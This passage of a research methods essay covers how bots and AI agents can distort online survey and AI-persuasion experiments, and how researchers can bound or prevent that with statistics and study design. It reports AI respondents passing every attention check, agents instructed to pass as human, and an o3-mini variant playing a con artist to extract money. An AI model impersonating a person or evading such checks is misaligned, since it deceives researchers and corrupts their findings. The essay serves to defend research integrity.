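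Many of the 15 yes-or-no questions asked about uncommon things, so almost no truthful respondent would say yes to ten of them. The problematic open-ended answers included gibberish, advertising slogans and replies such as "Very good" to a question about what politicians should know. The order effect is the extra support an answer gets from appearing first in the list. Pew randomised the order on 13 questions, and attentive people should answer much the same whatever the order.

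Trap questions and prescreening both improved the data, but some of the improvement follows from how they select respondents. Trap questions remove people who tend to say yes, so they were bound to reduce the number who said yes to everything. The prescreening service tests for the same habit and also checks an open-ended answer. The order effect is a fairer test because neither method selects on it directly. Trap questions did slightly better than prescreening on that test and removed far fewer respondents.

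Deletion also worked in a randomised comparison of answer order. When the answer came first, 43% of respondents said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally, compared with 34% when it came second, a difference of 9 points. Among respondents who passed the trap questions, the difference was 4 points. Ignoring Pew's survey weights, the mixture formula implies a difference of roughly 32 points among those who failed, so removing them brought the result closer to that of attentive respondents.

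Matching to official records made the data worse mainly because the respondents who declined to give their personal details were more reliable than those who agreed. Only 3% of those who declined said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Among those who declined, the order effect on the immigration question was just 2 points. Many were probably honest people who did not want to give a survey company their address, while bogus respondents seem to have agreed to whatever the survey asked.

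The database search failed to remove the bogus respondents. The share who said yes to everything was 12% both among those who gave their details and among those whom Pew matched. Some bogus respondents had evidently supplied a real voter's details, though not necessarily their own. Among matched respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29, the share reached 25%, up from 10% before screening.

All three methods made the estimate of the election result less accurate. Before screening, the sample showed Harris and Trump tied at 48%, but Trump had won by about 2 points. Genuine respondents in the sample leaned too far towards Harris, and bogus respondents had hidden this by disproportionately claiming to have voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study, respondents who said yes to everything had mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020, so bogus respondents may just name the winner. In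 an experiment, a lean shared by the treatment and control groups would cancel out.

Pew did its fieldwork before AI agents that can complete a survey were widely available. It classed only about 1% of the open-ended answers as probably AI-written, and those were easy to spot. The results are therefore good evidence about careless people and simple scripts, but they don't show that the same methods would remove today's agents. Westwood's AI respondent passed every trap question it received.

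### How exclusion can create an effect

Pew compared whole samples, but a persuasion experiment compares two groups. Excluding participants can make those groups differ even when it removes equal numbers from each. Suppose 1,000 people debate a chatbot that argues for a policy, while 1,000 others watch an unrelated video. None of the participants are bots, half of each group supports the policy, and the chatbot changes nobody's mind. At the end, 100 people in each group fail an attention check.

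In the video group, 50 supporters and 50 opponents fail. In the chatbot group, the debate annoys the policy's opponents, who rush through the remaining questions, so 75 opponents and 25 supporters fail. After the researcher removes everyone who failed, support is 450 out of 900 in the video group (50%) and 475 out of 900 in the chatbot group (52.8%). The chatbot seems to have raised support by 2.8 points, nearly as much as the chatbots moved American voters in the 2024 experiment.

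This error is usually called post-treatment bias. It can run in either direction and be of any size, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*. They reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers had selected or adjusted their data using something that the treatment could have affected. About a quarter of the 75 had dropped subjects on this basis.

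Montgomery and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how badly this can distort a result. They showed 1,234 workers on Mechanical Turk a short biography of a Colorado judge, and for half of them added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who placed the judge's politics close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The effect reversed because the mention of Trump made her look more conservative, so the people who placed her close to themselves were more conservative in that group than in the other.

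Many researchers check for this bias by testing whether equal numbers failed in each group. The chatbot example shows why that is not enough, and Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) prove it in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. (A manipulation check asks whether subjects noticed or understood the treatment.) They repeated an experiment on Americans' willingness to use nuclear weapons, in which the original researchers had dropped everyone who failed such a check. Similar shares of subjects failed in two versions of the scenario (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 25% of those who failed in the first version and 64% in the second.

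Aronow and colleagues had kept the answers of everyone who failed, so they could see how dropping those answers changed the result. The original finding held and looked stronger with everyone included, so exclusion had hidden part of an effect rather than created a false one. The original researchers could not have known this from the data they kept.

In research on AI persuasion, failure rates can differ greatly between groups. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment in which people imagined or received political outreach from either a human or an AI source and later had to say which it was. In the United States, 95% of the AI group answered correctly, but only 65% of the human group did, so removing everyone who was wrong would have excluded a much larger share of the human group. The researchers kept everyone in their main analysis. As a check,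 they used random assignment to estimate the effect of what people believed the source to be, and found the same overall pattern.

Field experiments have the same bias when they examine only the people who reply. Coppock (2019) discusses a study in which election officials received an email about voting rules from a sender with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of those from white names. The researchers then compared how friendly the answers were, but the officials who answered Latino names may differ from those who answered white names. A study that compares the tone of replies to AI and human comments on a forum has this problem even if every account belongs to a person.

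Removing bots after treatment can still be sound. An account is a bot or a person before the study assigns it to a group, so a detector that made no mistakes would remove the same accounts whichever group they were in. Removal can bias the estimate when the detector's mistakes depend on the treatment. Software that inspects everyone's browser in the same way is fairly safe, but a rule based on time spent in the chat is not, because the treatment can change how long people chat. A rule that removes anyone whose opinion jumped by more than 50 points is worse still, because it selects on the outcome the study is measuring.

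### Checks before treatment

Montgomery and colleagues advise researchers to finish all attention checks before assigning anyone to a group, because the treatment can't change who fails a check taken before it began. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment on how TikTok videos shape Americans' views of China, planned to exclude people only for failing such checks. If one group then lost more people than the other, the paper would also report how far the missing people could have changed the result.

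Early checks avoid post-treatment bias, but a question can change how people respond to whatever follows it. Blackwell and colleagues (2025) describe this tradeoff and note that the effect, called priming, lasted for weeks in some studies. A participant who has just had to prove that they are human may read a chatbot's arguments more suspiciously. Checks that run silently in the browser avoid this problem.

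Screening early also does not correct for people whom the check misjudges. Tyler (2025), in *Bounding causal effects in survey experiments with noncompliance or inattention*, reanalysed an experiment with 1,780 Germans who had all passed an initial attention check. Some read about investors buying up city apartments and the others about the health benefits of broccoli. Afterwards, about a quarter could not say what they had read. The text about investors raised support for expropriating large property companies by 9 points among all participants and by 13 points among those who could say what they had read.

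The 13 points cannot be taken as the effect on attentive people, because the later check had four options and someone guessing would pass it one time in four. Tyler calculated the possible range of the effect among people who would have paid attention to either text. Without an assumption about how the text affected attention, the range was −48 to 80 points. Assuming that the text about investors never made anyone more attentive narrowed it to 10–18 points. That assumption is plausible because the investor text was more complicated than the one about broccoli, but nearly all the precision depends on it.

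Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, offer a way to get a single number instead of a range. It needs three checks whose errors are unrelated to one another. If attentive people tend to pass all three and inattentive people pass only by luck, the pattern of agreement between the checks reveals what share of respondents were attentive, even though no single check is reliable. The method then divides the effect in the whole sample by that share:

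*effect on attentive respondents = effect on everyone / share who were attentive*

They applied it to a 2011 experiment in which 376 people read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that emphasised either public safety or free speech. Emphasising safety reduced support for allowing the rally by 36 points among everyone, by 40 among those who passed all four of the study's checks, and by 48 after the correction. The corrected figure implies that about 75% of respondents were attentive. Its 95% confidence interval is 34 to 62 points, so the three estimates may not really differ.

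Dividing the estimate by the share of attentive respondents follows from the mixture formula if bots ignore the treatment. Nakamura and Imai assume that the treatment has no average effect on inattentive respondents, which is reasonable for a script that clicks at random but not for a language model. Suppose the effect on people is 3 points and 10% of subjects are AI respondents who move 24 points, so the study measures 5.1. Dividing by 0.9 would raise the estimate to 5.7, further from the truth. In practice, the method would probably leave the estimate at 5.1, because language models pass attention checks and would count as attentive.

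### How wrong could the result be?

A researcher who can't identify the bots can still calculate the most they could have distorted the estimate. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, developed the method for data in which an unknown minority of records are wrong. It requires only an upper limit on the size of that minority.

Suppose 1,000 subjects talk to a chatbot, and 500 (50%) then agree with a policy. In a comparison group of 1,000, 440 (44%) agree, so the measured effect is 6 percentage points. The researcher believes that at most 50 subjects (5%) in each group are bots but does not know which ones.

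The human effect is smallest if all 50 bots in the treatment group agreed and all 50 in the comparison group disagreed. In that case, 450 of the 950 people in the treatment group (47.4%) and 440 of the 950 in the comparison group (46.3%) would have agreed, an effect of about 1 point. The effect is largest if the bots did the opposite. The numbers of people who agreed would then be 500 (52.6%) and 390 (41.1%), an effect of nearly 12 points.

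If *d* is the measured effect and π is the largest plausible share of bots, both written as fractions, the two limits are:

*lowest human effect = (d − π) / (1 − π)*

*highest human effect = (d + π) / (1 − π)*

The lower limit is above zero only when π is smaller than *d*. Fewer than 6% of the subjects must therefore be bots for a 6-point effect to establish that people moved in the chatbot's direction. The limits hold even if one group contains more bots than the other, as long as the share of bots in each group stays within the assumed maximum. They are therefore useful when bots may have dropped out of the groups at different rates.

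The same formulas give valid limits for answers on a scale from 0 to 100, once the answers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the Science study of British adults, the chatbots' effect was 9.4 points. If 3.7% of the participants were bots, the effect on people would lie between 5.9 and 13.6 points, however the bots behaved. For the American voters, the effect was 3.0 points. If 6.1% were bots, the effect on people would lie between −3.3 and 9.7 points, so the chatbots could have moved people in the opposite direction from the one intended.

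These limits are deliberately pessimistic. The lower one holds only if every bot would agree after the treatment and disagree without it. A researcher can narrow the range by assuming less extreme behaviour, for example that the treatment moved bots by between 0 and 34 points. Westwood's AI respondents moved by 34 points in the military strike experiment. The table applies both approaches to the measured effect of 6 points. Its last column also assumes that the groups contain equal shares of bots.

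| Largest share of bots | Human effect, whatever the bots did | Human effect if bots moved 0 to 34 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1 to 7.1 | 5.7 to 6.1 |
| 5% | 1.1 to 11.6 | 4.5 to 6.3 |
| 10% | −4.4 to 17.8 | 2.9 to 6.7 |

With 10% bots, only the second approach determines the sign of the effect. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe. Publishing both columns lets readers who distrust the 34-point figure use the wider range instead.

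These ranges leave out sampling error, which can matter more than the bots. With no bots, a 6-point difference would be statistically significant with about 530 people in each group. With up to 5% bots, the lower limit is about 1 point, and the study would need about 19,000 people in each group to show that it is above zero.

The calculation also changes when the suspect answers come from people who used a chatbot. The researcher can leave a bot out of the average because the study isn't meant to measure its opinion, but a person who let ChatGPT choose a rating has a relevant opinion that is missing from the data. Horowitz and Manski treat this case separately, and its limits are wider. If up to 5% of the answers in each group are false in this way, the true level of agreement could be 5 points higher or lower in either group, and the effect could be anywhere from −4 to 16 points. The sign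 of the effect is then certain only if the share of false answers is below half the measured effect of 6 points, or 3%.

If the researcher knows exactly which answers are false, that range narrows from 20 points to 10. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the formula for a trial in which the unusable answers are marked. The researcher no longer has to allow for errors among the other 95%, so only the missing true answers are in doubt. A detector can provide such marks only if it catches every false answer and never flags a true one.

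### Comparing several exclusion rules

A simpler safeguard is to report the result for everyone and then again under stricter rules about whom to include. Researchers should choose the rules before seeing the data so that they can't pick whichever one gives the most attractive result. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on how the public judges congresswomen, registered three rules in advance. The first kept all 3,845 people who completed the study after random assignment, the second kept the 3,601 who passed an attention check, and the third kept only those who had also passed an audio test on the first attempt.

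The third rule removed only seven more respondents than the second, so those two analyses were almost certain to give similar results. Comparing several rules is informative only if they remove different respondents for different reasons. In a persuasion study, one rule might use an attention check, another browser data and a third typing records, all collected before the treatment.

Agreement between the rules is reassuring only about respondents that at least one rule can catch. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in several countries on how people want AI regulated, about 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check. The results for those 8,631 respondents were much the same as for the full sample, with slightly stronger preferences. That would be expected if those who failed had added noise by not reading carefully. But an AI agent would probably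 pass the check, so the comparison can't show how many agents took part or how they affected the results.

Results are harder to interpret when different rules for removing suspected bots give different estimates, because comparing the rules doesn't show which estimate is right. If the effect shrinks when a researcher removes suspected bots, the bots may have inflated it. But the rule may also have removed real people who were easier to persuade, such as second-language speakers, or removed different kinds of people from the two groups being compared.

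### Verifying a random subsample

To find out which estimate is right, researchers need to know for certain whether some of the respondents are people. They can choose a few hundred at random and check each one by a method too expensive to use on everyone, such as the video interviews that Litman's team used on Mechanical Turk. The result gives them an upper limit on π to put into the formulas. If 300 randomly chosen respondents all prove to be people, the share of bots is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. In the example with a 6-point effect, this narrows the worst-case range to 5–7 points.

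The subsample can also correct for a detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 respondents, and the researcher interviews 50 of the flagged respondents and 150 of the rest, chosen at random within each group. If 20 of the 50 and 147 of the 150 are people, the full sample contains about 40 flagged people and 882 unflagged ones, so about 7.8% of respondents are bots. Deleting everyone the detector flagged would have removed about 40 people and left about 18 bots in the sample.

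The researcher can then calculate the human effect by giving each set of verified people its proper weight. If the argument moved the flagged people by 6 points and the unflagged people by 3, the average is:

*(40 × 6 + 882 × 3) / 922 = 3.1 points*

This estimate includes the people whom the detector misjudged, but it depends on only 167 interviews. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, its margin of error is more than 7 points, too large to detect a 3-point effect. The interviews are therefore more useful for estimating π and checking whether the bots reacted to the treatment, while the measured effect comes from the full sample.

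The method fails if the respondents who most need checking avoid the interview. If 60 of the 300 don't respond, in the worst case all 60 are bots, and a 20% share of bots could leave even the sign of a 6-point effect in doubt. Replacing them with volunteers would repeat the mistake of the voter-file match, where respondents who were willing to give personal details tended to provide worse data. When people drop out of an experiment, Montgomery and colleagues recommend collecting the missing answers from some of them and calculating bounds to account for those who still can't be reached. Researchers can do the same here by offering a random sample of the 60 a larger payment for an interview.

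The interview also has to establish who answered the survey, not just who owns the account. An interviewer could ask what the chatbot argued, but honest participants may have forgotten, and the comparison group never talked to it. A fairer test would ask both groups about something everyone saw before the treatment.

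## Which study designs can show that people were persuaded?

In the most convincing design, researchers recruit people through a channel that software cannot join by itself, treat them on a platform they already use, and measure an outcome that takes money or effort to fake with a bot. They also estimate how many participants let an AI take part for them, because real people can still do this after being recruited.

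### Recruiting offline, treating online

Political scientists worked out most of this design before language models were a concern. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) discusses experiments that deliver the treatment and the survey separately, such as a canvasser's visit followed by an online survey. Researchers start from a sampling frame, a defined list of people such as registered voters. They invite people on the list to take a first survey, and assign them to groups only after they complete it. In a test, online recruits from such a list compared favourably with a phone panel in how well they represented the population. Broockman and colleagues then used the full design in a door-to-door canvassing experiment.

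Nobody can volunteer for a randomly drawn sample. SSRS, an American survey company that recruits its panel through random addresses and phone numbers, points out that a fraudster would have to be drawn by chance and could then join only once, through a unique link. Suppose one adult in 1,000 would run AI agents for money. If everyone is equally likely to respond, these people would make up about 0.1% of a random sample. In an opt-in panel where each of them holds 50 accounts and everyone else holds one, they would control almost 5% of the accounts.

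The treatment can still happen on a real platform. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* describes free software that invites Reddit users to a study, obtains their consent, randomly assigns them to a chatbot or a control group, and records what they post before and after. The software reads usernames from a list, which researchers would normally compile from activity on Reddit. They could instead list the usernames given to them by people they recruited by mail, and confirm that each person controls the account by sending it a code to enter in the survey.

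A reply to a recruitment letter shows that somebody at a sampled address joined the study, but not who reads the messages on Reddit, and the recruit could paste them into ChatGPT. Postal recruitment is also expensive. If one letter in ten brings in a recruit and one recruit in four uses Reddit, each participant requires 40 letters. Recruiting in person lets the researcher see the participant, but travel usually restricts the study to a few places.

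### A random sample alongside an opt-in panel

Researchers who cannot afford to recruit everyone at random can run a smaller probability sample alongside an opt-in one. SSRS uses the probability sample to train an algorithm, called an isolation forest, on what genuine answers look like. The algorithm repeatedly splits respondents at a random point on a randomly chosen question. A respondent with an unusual combination of answers is separated from everyone else after only a few splits and gets a low score. SSRS finds the score that cuts off the lowest 1% of the probability sample and removes every opt-in respondent who scores below it.

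In one survey, nearly 9% of the opt-in respondents failed at least two of six quality checks, compared with 1% or less of SSRS's own panel. About 7% of the opt-in respondents said they received worker's compensation, Social Security and food assistance, though almost no American receives all three. After an algorithm removed suspect respondents, this fell to about 3%. The algorithm worked much less well when trained on the opt-in sample, where bogus respondents were common enough to look normal. SSRS benefits from this conclusion because it sells access to its panel, but other researchers with both kinds of sample could easily repeat the test.

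The method finds odd combinations of answers, so it would probably miss an AI agent that keeps to a plausible persona. In an experiment, researchers should train and apply it using only answers given before the treatment, to avoid post-treatment bias.

A parallel sample can provide a more direct test if researchers run the whole experiment in both that sample and the opt-in panel. Similar effects would suggest that bots in the panel did little harm. But comparing two effects requires many people. If a tenth of the panel's subjects are very suggestible bots, they could raise a true effect of 3 points to 5.1. To distinguish the two, a study would need about 4,500 people in each of its four groups, assuming answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

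### Vetted panels and platform records

Some companies keep a long-term panel and check its members repeatedly. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists what an agent would need to stay in its panel: an American mobile number from a paid carrier, details that match public records, a constant location, and consistent answers across surveys over weeks and months. Verasight also limits how many surveys a member can take, which reduces the income from a fake account.

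These hurdles make it expensive to run many accounts, but they would not stop a genuine member from having an AI agent answer a survey. Verasight's article gives no error rates, though the company's panel did about as well as Prolific when the university researchers compared seven panels.

A social platform could check accounts more thoroughly, since it holds login and device records. Before the study, it could give each account a bot-risk score and share only that score with the researchers, who would then assign accounts to groups within each level of risk. If the argument worked as well on the lowest-risk accounts as on the rest, bots would be an unlikely explanation for the result.

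Platforms have a financial reason not to cooperate. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit earned $847 million of its $895 million revenue in one quarter from advertisements beside posts that the company describes as human conversation. A study that found many bots among those posts could cost Reddit money. Before the study, researchers would therefore need a signed agreement that lets them publish whatever they find.

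### Proving personhood without giving a name

A personhood credential would let participants prove that they are people without telling the researcher who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes a system with an issuer, a user and a service provider, which here would be the survey. The issuer checks once that the user is a real person and gives them a digital credential. When the user opens a survey, their device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the device holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

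The device can also prove that its owner has not used the credential in this study before. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes this as a limit each service can set for itself. One person could then enter a study only once, so a fraudster who wanted 50 places would need 50 credentials.

The owner of a credential could still sell it, or unlock it and let an agent take part in the study instead. If 2% of the people in a study do this, agents make up 2% of the subjects. The credential is therefore a good defence against one operator with many accounts, but it does little to stop many people from each delegating a single survey. Researchers would also need an issuer that most of their subjects trust.

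### Outcomes that are costly to fake

Bots can supply some outcomes, such as upvotes, very cheaply. Novaknown found upvotes on sale for two cents each and calculated that about 40 cents' worth would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. A study that counts upvotes therefore needs good evidence about who cast them.

Some experiments measure persuasion by counting real actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults from Prolific for two experiments. A chatbot tried to persuade most of them to sign a real petition on a subject such as animal welfare or voting reform, while a control group chatted about something neutral. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a petition website. The chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September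 2025 and by 19.7 in March 2026.

An agent can type a name and an email address, and the researchers did not store these details, so they cannot check them now. But bots could explain the whole effect only if they made up at least 12.8% of the first sample and 19.7% of the second, and these minimums assume that every bot signed after the persuasive chat and none did after the neutral one. The researchers had also excluded anyone who failed Cloudflare Turnstile, an automated test for bots.

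The first experiment also let participants click up to 100 times to raise money for the petition's sponsor, which is tedious for a person but easy for software. The persuasive chat added only 2.3 clicks on average. Bots could produce this effect if they made up 2.3% of the sample and clicked 100 times after the persuasive chat but not at all after the neutral one. The effect was not significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

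Donations are harder to attribute to bots run for profit. Participants in the treatment group gave away 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus, or about 8 pence. But the sums in these experiments are small, and the effect may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with canvassers, and when they gave the participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either on donations.

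Recorded turnout is even better protected against bots, because a bot cannot vote. Northeastern University reported in 2026 on a national experiment that measured how text messages affected turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections. If researchers take names from the electoral register and look up who voted, software that reads the messages can only make the measured effect smaller. But the register does not show whom people voted for, and effects on turnout are usually small. With turnout near 50%, detecting an increase of one percentage point takes about 40,000 people in each group.

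Researchers cannot simply measure behaviour instead of opinion, because the two may respond to different arguments. Across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first petition experiment, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of only 0.05. With 15 versions, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. But in the second experiment, the strategy of supplying facts, which was among the best at changing attitudes, was the worst of eight at producing signatures. Researchers who want to know whether people changed their minds still have to ask them what they think, preferably again some weeks later, and preferably interview a random few.

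### Awards on Reddit

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) selected 2,442 posts and comments from 12 general-interest Reddit forums between April 2025 and January 2026. They randomly assigned each one to a control group or to one of eight $1 awards. The award came from either an apparently human account or a labelled bot, and its message either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or integrity or said that the post had won a lottery. They also planned to measure behaviour on Wikipedia and DonorsChoose, but they appear to have published results only for Reddit.

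None of the awards made recipients write more over the next 12 hours. People who won a bot's lottery wrote less than the control group (p = 0.009 for total words). Posts by people whom the "human" account had praised for integrity drew more votes (p = 0.048). Oda and colleagues did not correct these p-values for the number of tests. A standard correction for comparing eight awards with the control group requires a p-value of about 0.006 or less, and none of the differences meets that threshold. The researchers think the experiment may have been too small for nine conditions, and that Reddit's changes to its award system may have made awards less meaningful.

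Bots among the recipients probably do not explain the lack of an effect. The researchers chose accounts that were at least 30 days old and had 10 to 499 comments, but they did not report testing whether people ran them. Even if a fifth of the recipients had been inert bots, the average effect across all recipients would still have been four-fifths of any effect on people.

Private replies are the best sign that people noticed the awards. Recipients were more likely to reply to the "human" account than to the bot, and less likely to give thanks for a lottery prize than for praise of their logic or integrity. A simple script would not make these distinctions, though a language model might. Among recipients who had replied, the researchers found that those praised for integrity wrote more than the control group. This comparison has the post-treatment bias that exclusion rules can create, because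 someone who answers a message is evidently active that day, while the control group includes people who had logged off.

The experiment also tested Reddit's defences, because software ran the "human" accounts too. Reddit shadow-banned two of them six months after the awards began and left the others alone.

### Why judged persuasiveness is not changed opinion

Another approach uses human raters instead of forum users. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) describes an evaluation that used existing posts from r/ChangeMyView and human replies that had been persuasive. OpenAI's models also wrote replies to the posts. Raters then read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 grades, OpenAI calculated that a random reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini had about an 80% to 90% chance of scoring higher than a random human reply.

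These grades are judgements about an argument. The raters did not report their own opinions before and after reading, and the method did not require them to hold the original poster's view. The percentile also does not show the size of any difference. If every AI reply scored 3 and every human reply scored 2, the AI would beat humans 100% of the time, even if neither had changed anyone's mind. The advertising experiment on Meta's platforms showed that judgements can be poor predictors of behaviour.

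The evaluation does remove one source of contamination, because no bot among the original posters can award a delta. The data come from raters instead, though, and OpenAI does not explain how it recruited them or ensured that they did not use AI. OpenAI could turn the evaluation into a persuasion experiment by choosing raters who hold the view in question, asking for their opinion before and after they read a reply, and giving some of them an irrelevant reply.

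### A neutral chat and known AI agents

A control group that has a neutral conversation is easier to compare with the treatment group than one that watches a video. Both groups chat, so they have similar reasons to quit, and a detector can search both sets of messages for AI-written text. In the first two of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, fewer people dropped out of the AI and neutral-chat groups than the groups with human persuaders. AI remained more persuasive than people when the researchers calculated how much this uneven dropout could have distorted the results.

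A neutral conversation also helps when many people ignore the chatbot. If only a quarter of those invited answer its first message, comparing everyone invited would shrink the average effect to a quarter and require 16 times as many people as if everyone had replied. If both groups receive the same first message and their conversations differ only after a reply, researchers can compare just those who replied and need to invite only four times as many. Canvassing studies use a placebo in this way to compare people who open the door.

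The topic has to be neutral for the question under study. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used fluoride, recycling, antibiotics and artificial sweeteners. Recycling is an odd choice because some of the petitions concern trees and the climate, although any resulting error would probably make the chatbot look less persuasive than it is.

Researchers can also run AI agents through a copy of the study, assigning them to the same groups as people and keeping their answers in a separate file. The difference in outcomes between the agents' groups estimates the effect on bots in the mixture formula, and the share of agents that the checks catch estimates the checks' sensitivity. A persuasion study could generate conversations this way, much as Wang and colleagues generated survey answers. Some agents need instructions to pass as people, because the ordinary products that Xu and Malkin tested often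 refused to take part or identified themselves as AI.

The choice of outcome matters for seeded agents, as it did for the simulated matchmaking customers. In another of OpenAI's tests, a model played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which had an imaginary $100. A version of o3-mini without the final safety training got a payment in 79% of the conversations but only 9% of the money. Bots that give as GPT-4o did, often but in small amounts, would badly distort a count of donors but affect the average donation much less.

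Researchers cannot find out how many agents are in a panel by adding agents of their own. They can test how long known agents last there, but they need the panel company's agreement because the agents would contaminate other people's studies.

### Consent, privacy, exclusion and realism

Verification and consent usually go together, since researchers can hardly check people's identities without telling them about the study. Oda and colleagues obtained no consent and plan to debrief users with a public post when their paper comes out. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* recommends working with a forum's moderators and sending invitations through their messaging system. Users who reply "yes" join, and those who refuse are not contacted again. After the dispute over the Zurich experiment, moderators are also more likely to tolerate this approach.

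Consent does not bias the comparison if participants are randomly assigned after they give it, but the result describes only people willing to talk to a chatbot. They may also argue differently when they know researchers are watching. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for opinions in a broad survey days before and after the conversation and, if an ethics committee agrees, by withholding the exact purpose until the end. Kalla's eight-week experiment showed that volunteers can take part in a study of covert persuasion.

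Linking a postal address to a Reddit account creates a serious privacy risk, because people discuss illness, debt and politics there under pseudonyms. The recruiting company could keep the addresses and the researchers could keep the usernames, linked only by a random code that both delete afterwards. A personhood credential would be safer because nobody would have to create records linking addresses to accounts.

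Every check also excludes some people. Requiring a paid mobile contract shuts out some poor people, and Prolific warns that its bot check may wrongly flag participants who use assistive technology. In Pew's survey, the people who declined to give their name and address were more reliable than those who agreed. Researchers should therefore offer participants more than one way to prove they are human and record who refuses each.

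### A worked protocol

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot on Reddit can raise Americans' support for a housing policy by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, where answers have a standard deviation of 25. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect:

*people per group = 16 × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,110*

If 5% of the subjects are inert bots, dividing by 0.95² raises the required sample to about 1,230 subjects per group, or 2,460 in all. If a fifth of the participants will not return for the last survey, the study has to start with about 3,080.

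The researchers recruit Reddit users from an existing probability panel, so they don't have to post about 100,000 letters. Participants confirm their accounts with a code and answer questions on ten policies, including the housing policy. This first survey also includes explicit instructions about AI, a question about its use, keystroke records and open-ended attention checks, all of which Xu and Malkin recommend. The researchers exclude anyone who fails a preregistered rule, and only then assign the rest to groups.

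A few days later, a chatbot sends everyone the same greeting on Reddit. After each person's first reply, it argues for the policy with half of the participants and discusses cooking with the others. A week later, all of them answer the ten policy questions again and decide how much of a $1 bonus to give to a housing charity. The researchers invite enough people for 1,230 in each group to reply to the greeting and finish the study.

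The researchers then choose 300 participants at random for a video interview about material that both groups saw in the first survey. If all 300 attend and prove to have answered the survey themselves, bots probably make up no more than 1% of the sample. If the measured effect is 3 points, the effect on people would then be between 2 and 4 points, whatever the bots did. If the researchers could only assume that bots made up no more than 5% of the sample, the range would be −2.1 to 8.4 points.

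The first survey also makes the result more precise. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answer cuts the sampling error from about ±2 points to ±1.2. The lower limit of 2 points is clearly above zero only with this adjustment.

Meanwhile, 400 seeded agents, half in each group, go through a copy of the study to estimate the argument's effect on agents to within about 5 points. This adds about $2,500 at $6.23 a run, the cost of the most evasive agent in the comparison of seven panels. If the argument moves agents by 30 points, and they make up 1% of the main study's sample, they would raise the measured effect by only about 0.3 points.

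### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a study's exposure to bots if the report gives:

- who recruited and paid the subjects, through which channel and on what dates, since agents change quickly
- every check for bots or AI use, its threshold, whether it came before or after assignment, and how many subjects failed it in each group
- how many subjects the researchers verified as people, by what method, and how many refused
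- losses in each group, including deleted posts and banned accounts
- the effect for everyone, the effect under each exclusion rule, and the range of human effects for a stated maximum share of bots
- the models, instructions and results of any seeded agents
- financial ties to the panel, platform or maker of the detector
- the data and code, with a reason for anything withheld. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, keep most of their transcripts private because they often contain personal data, but publish the measurements they made from them.
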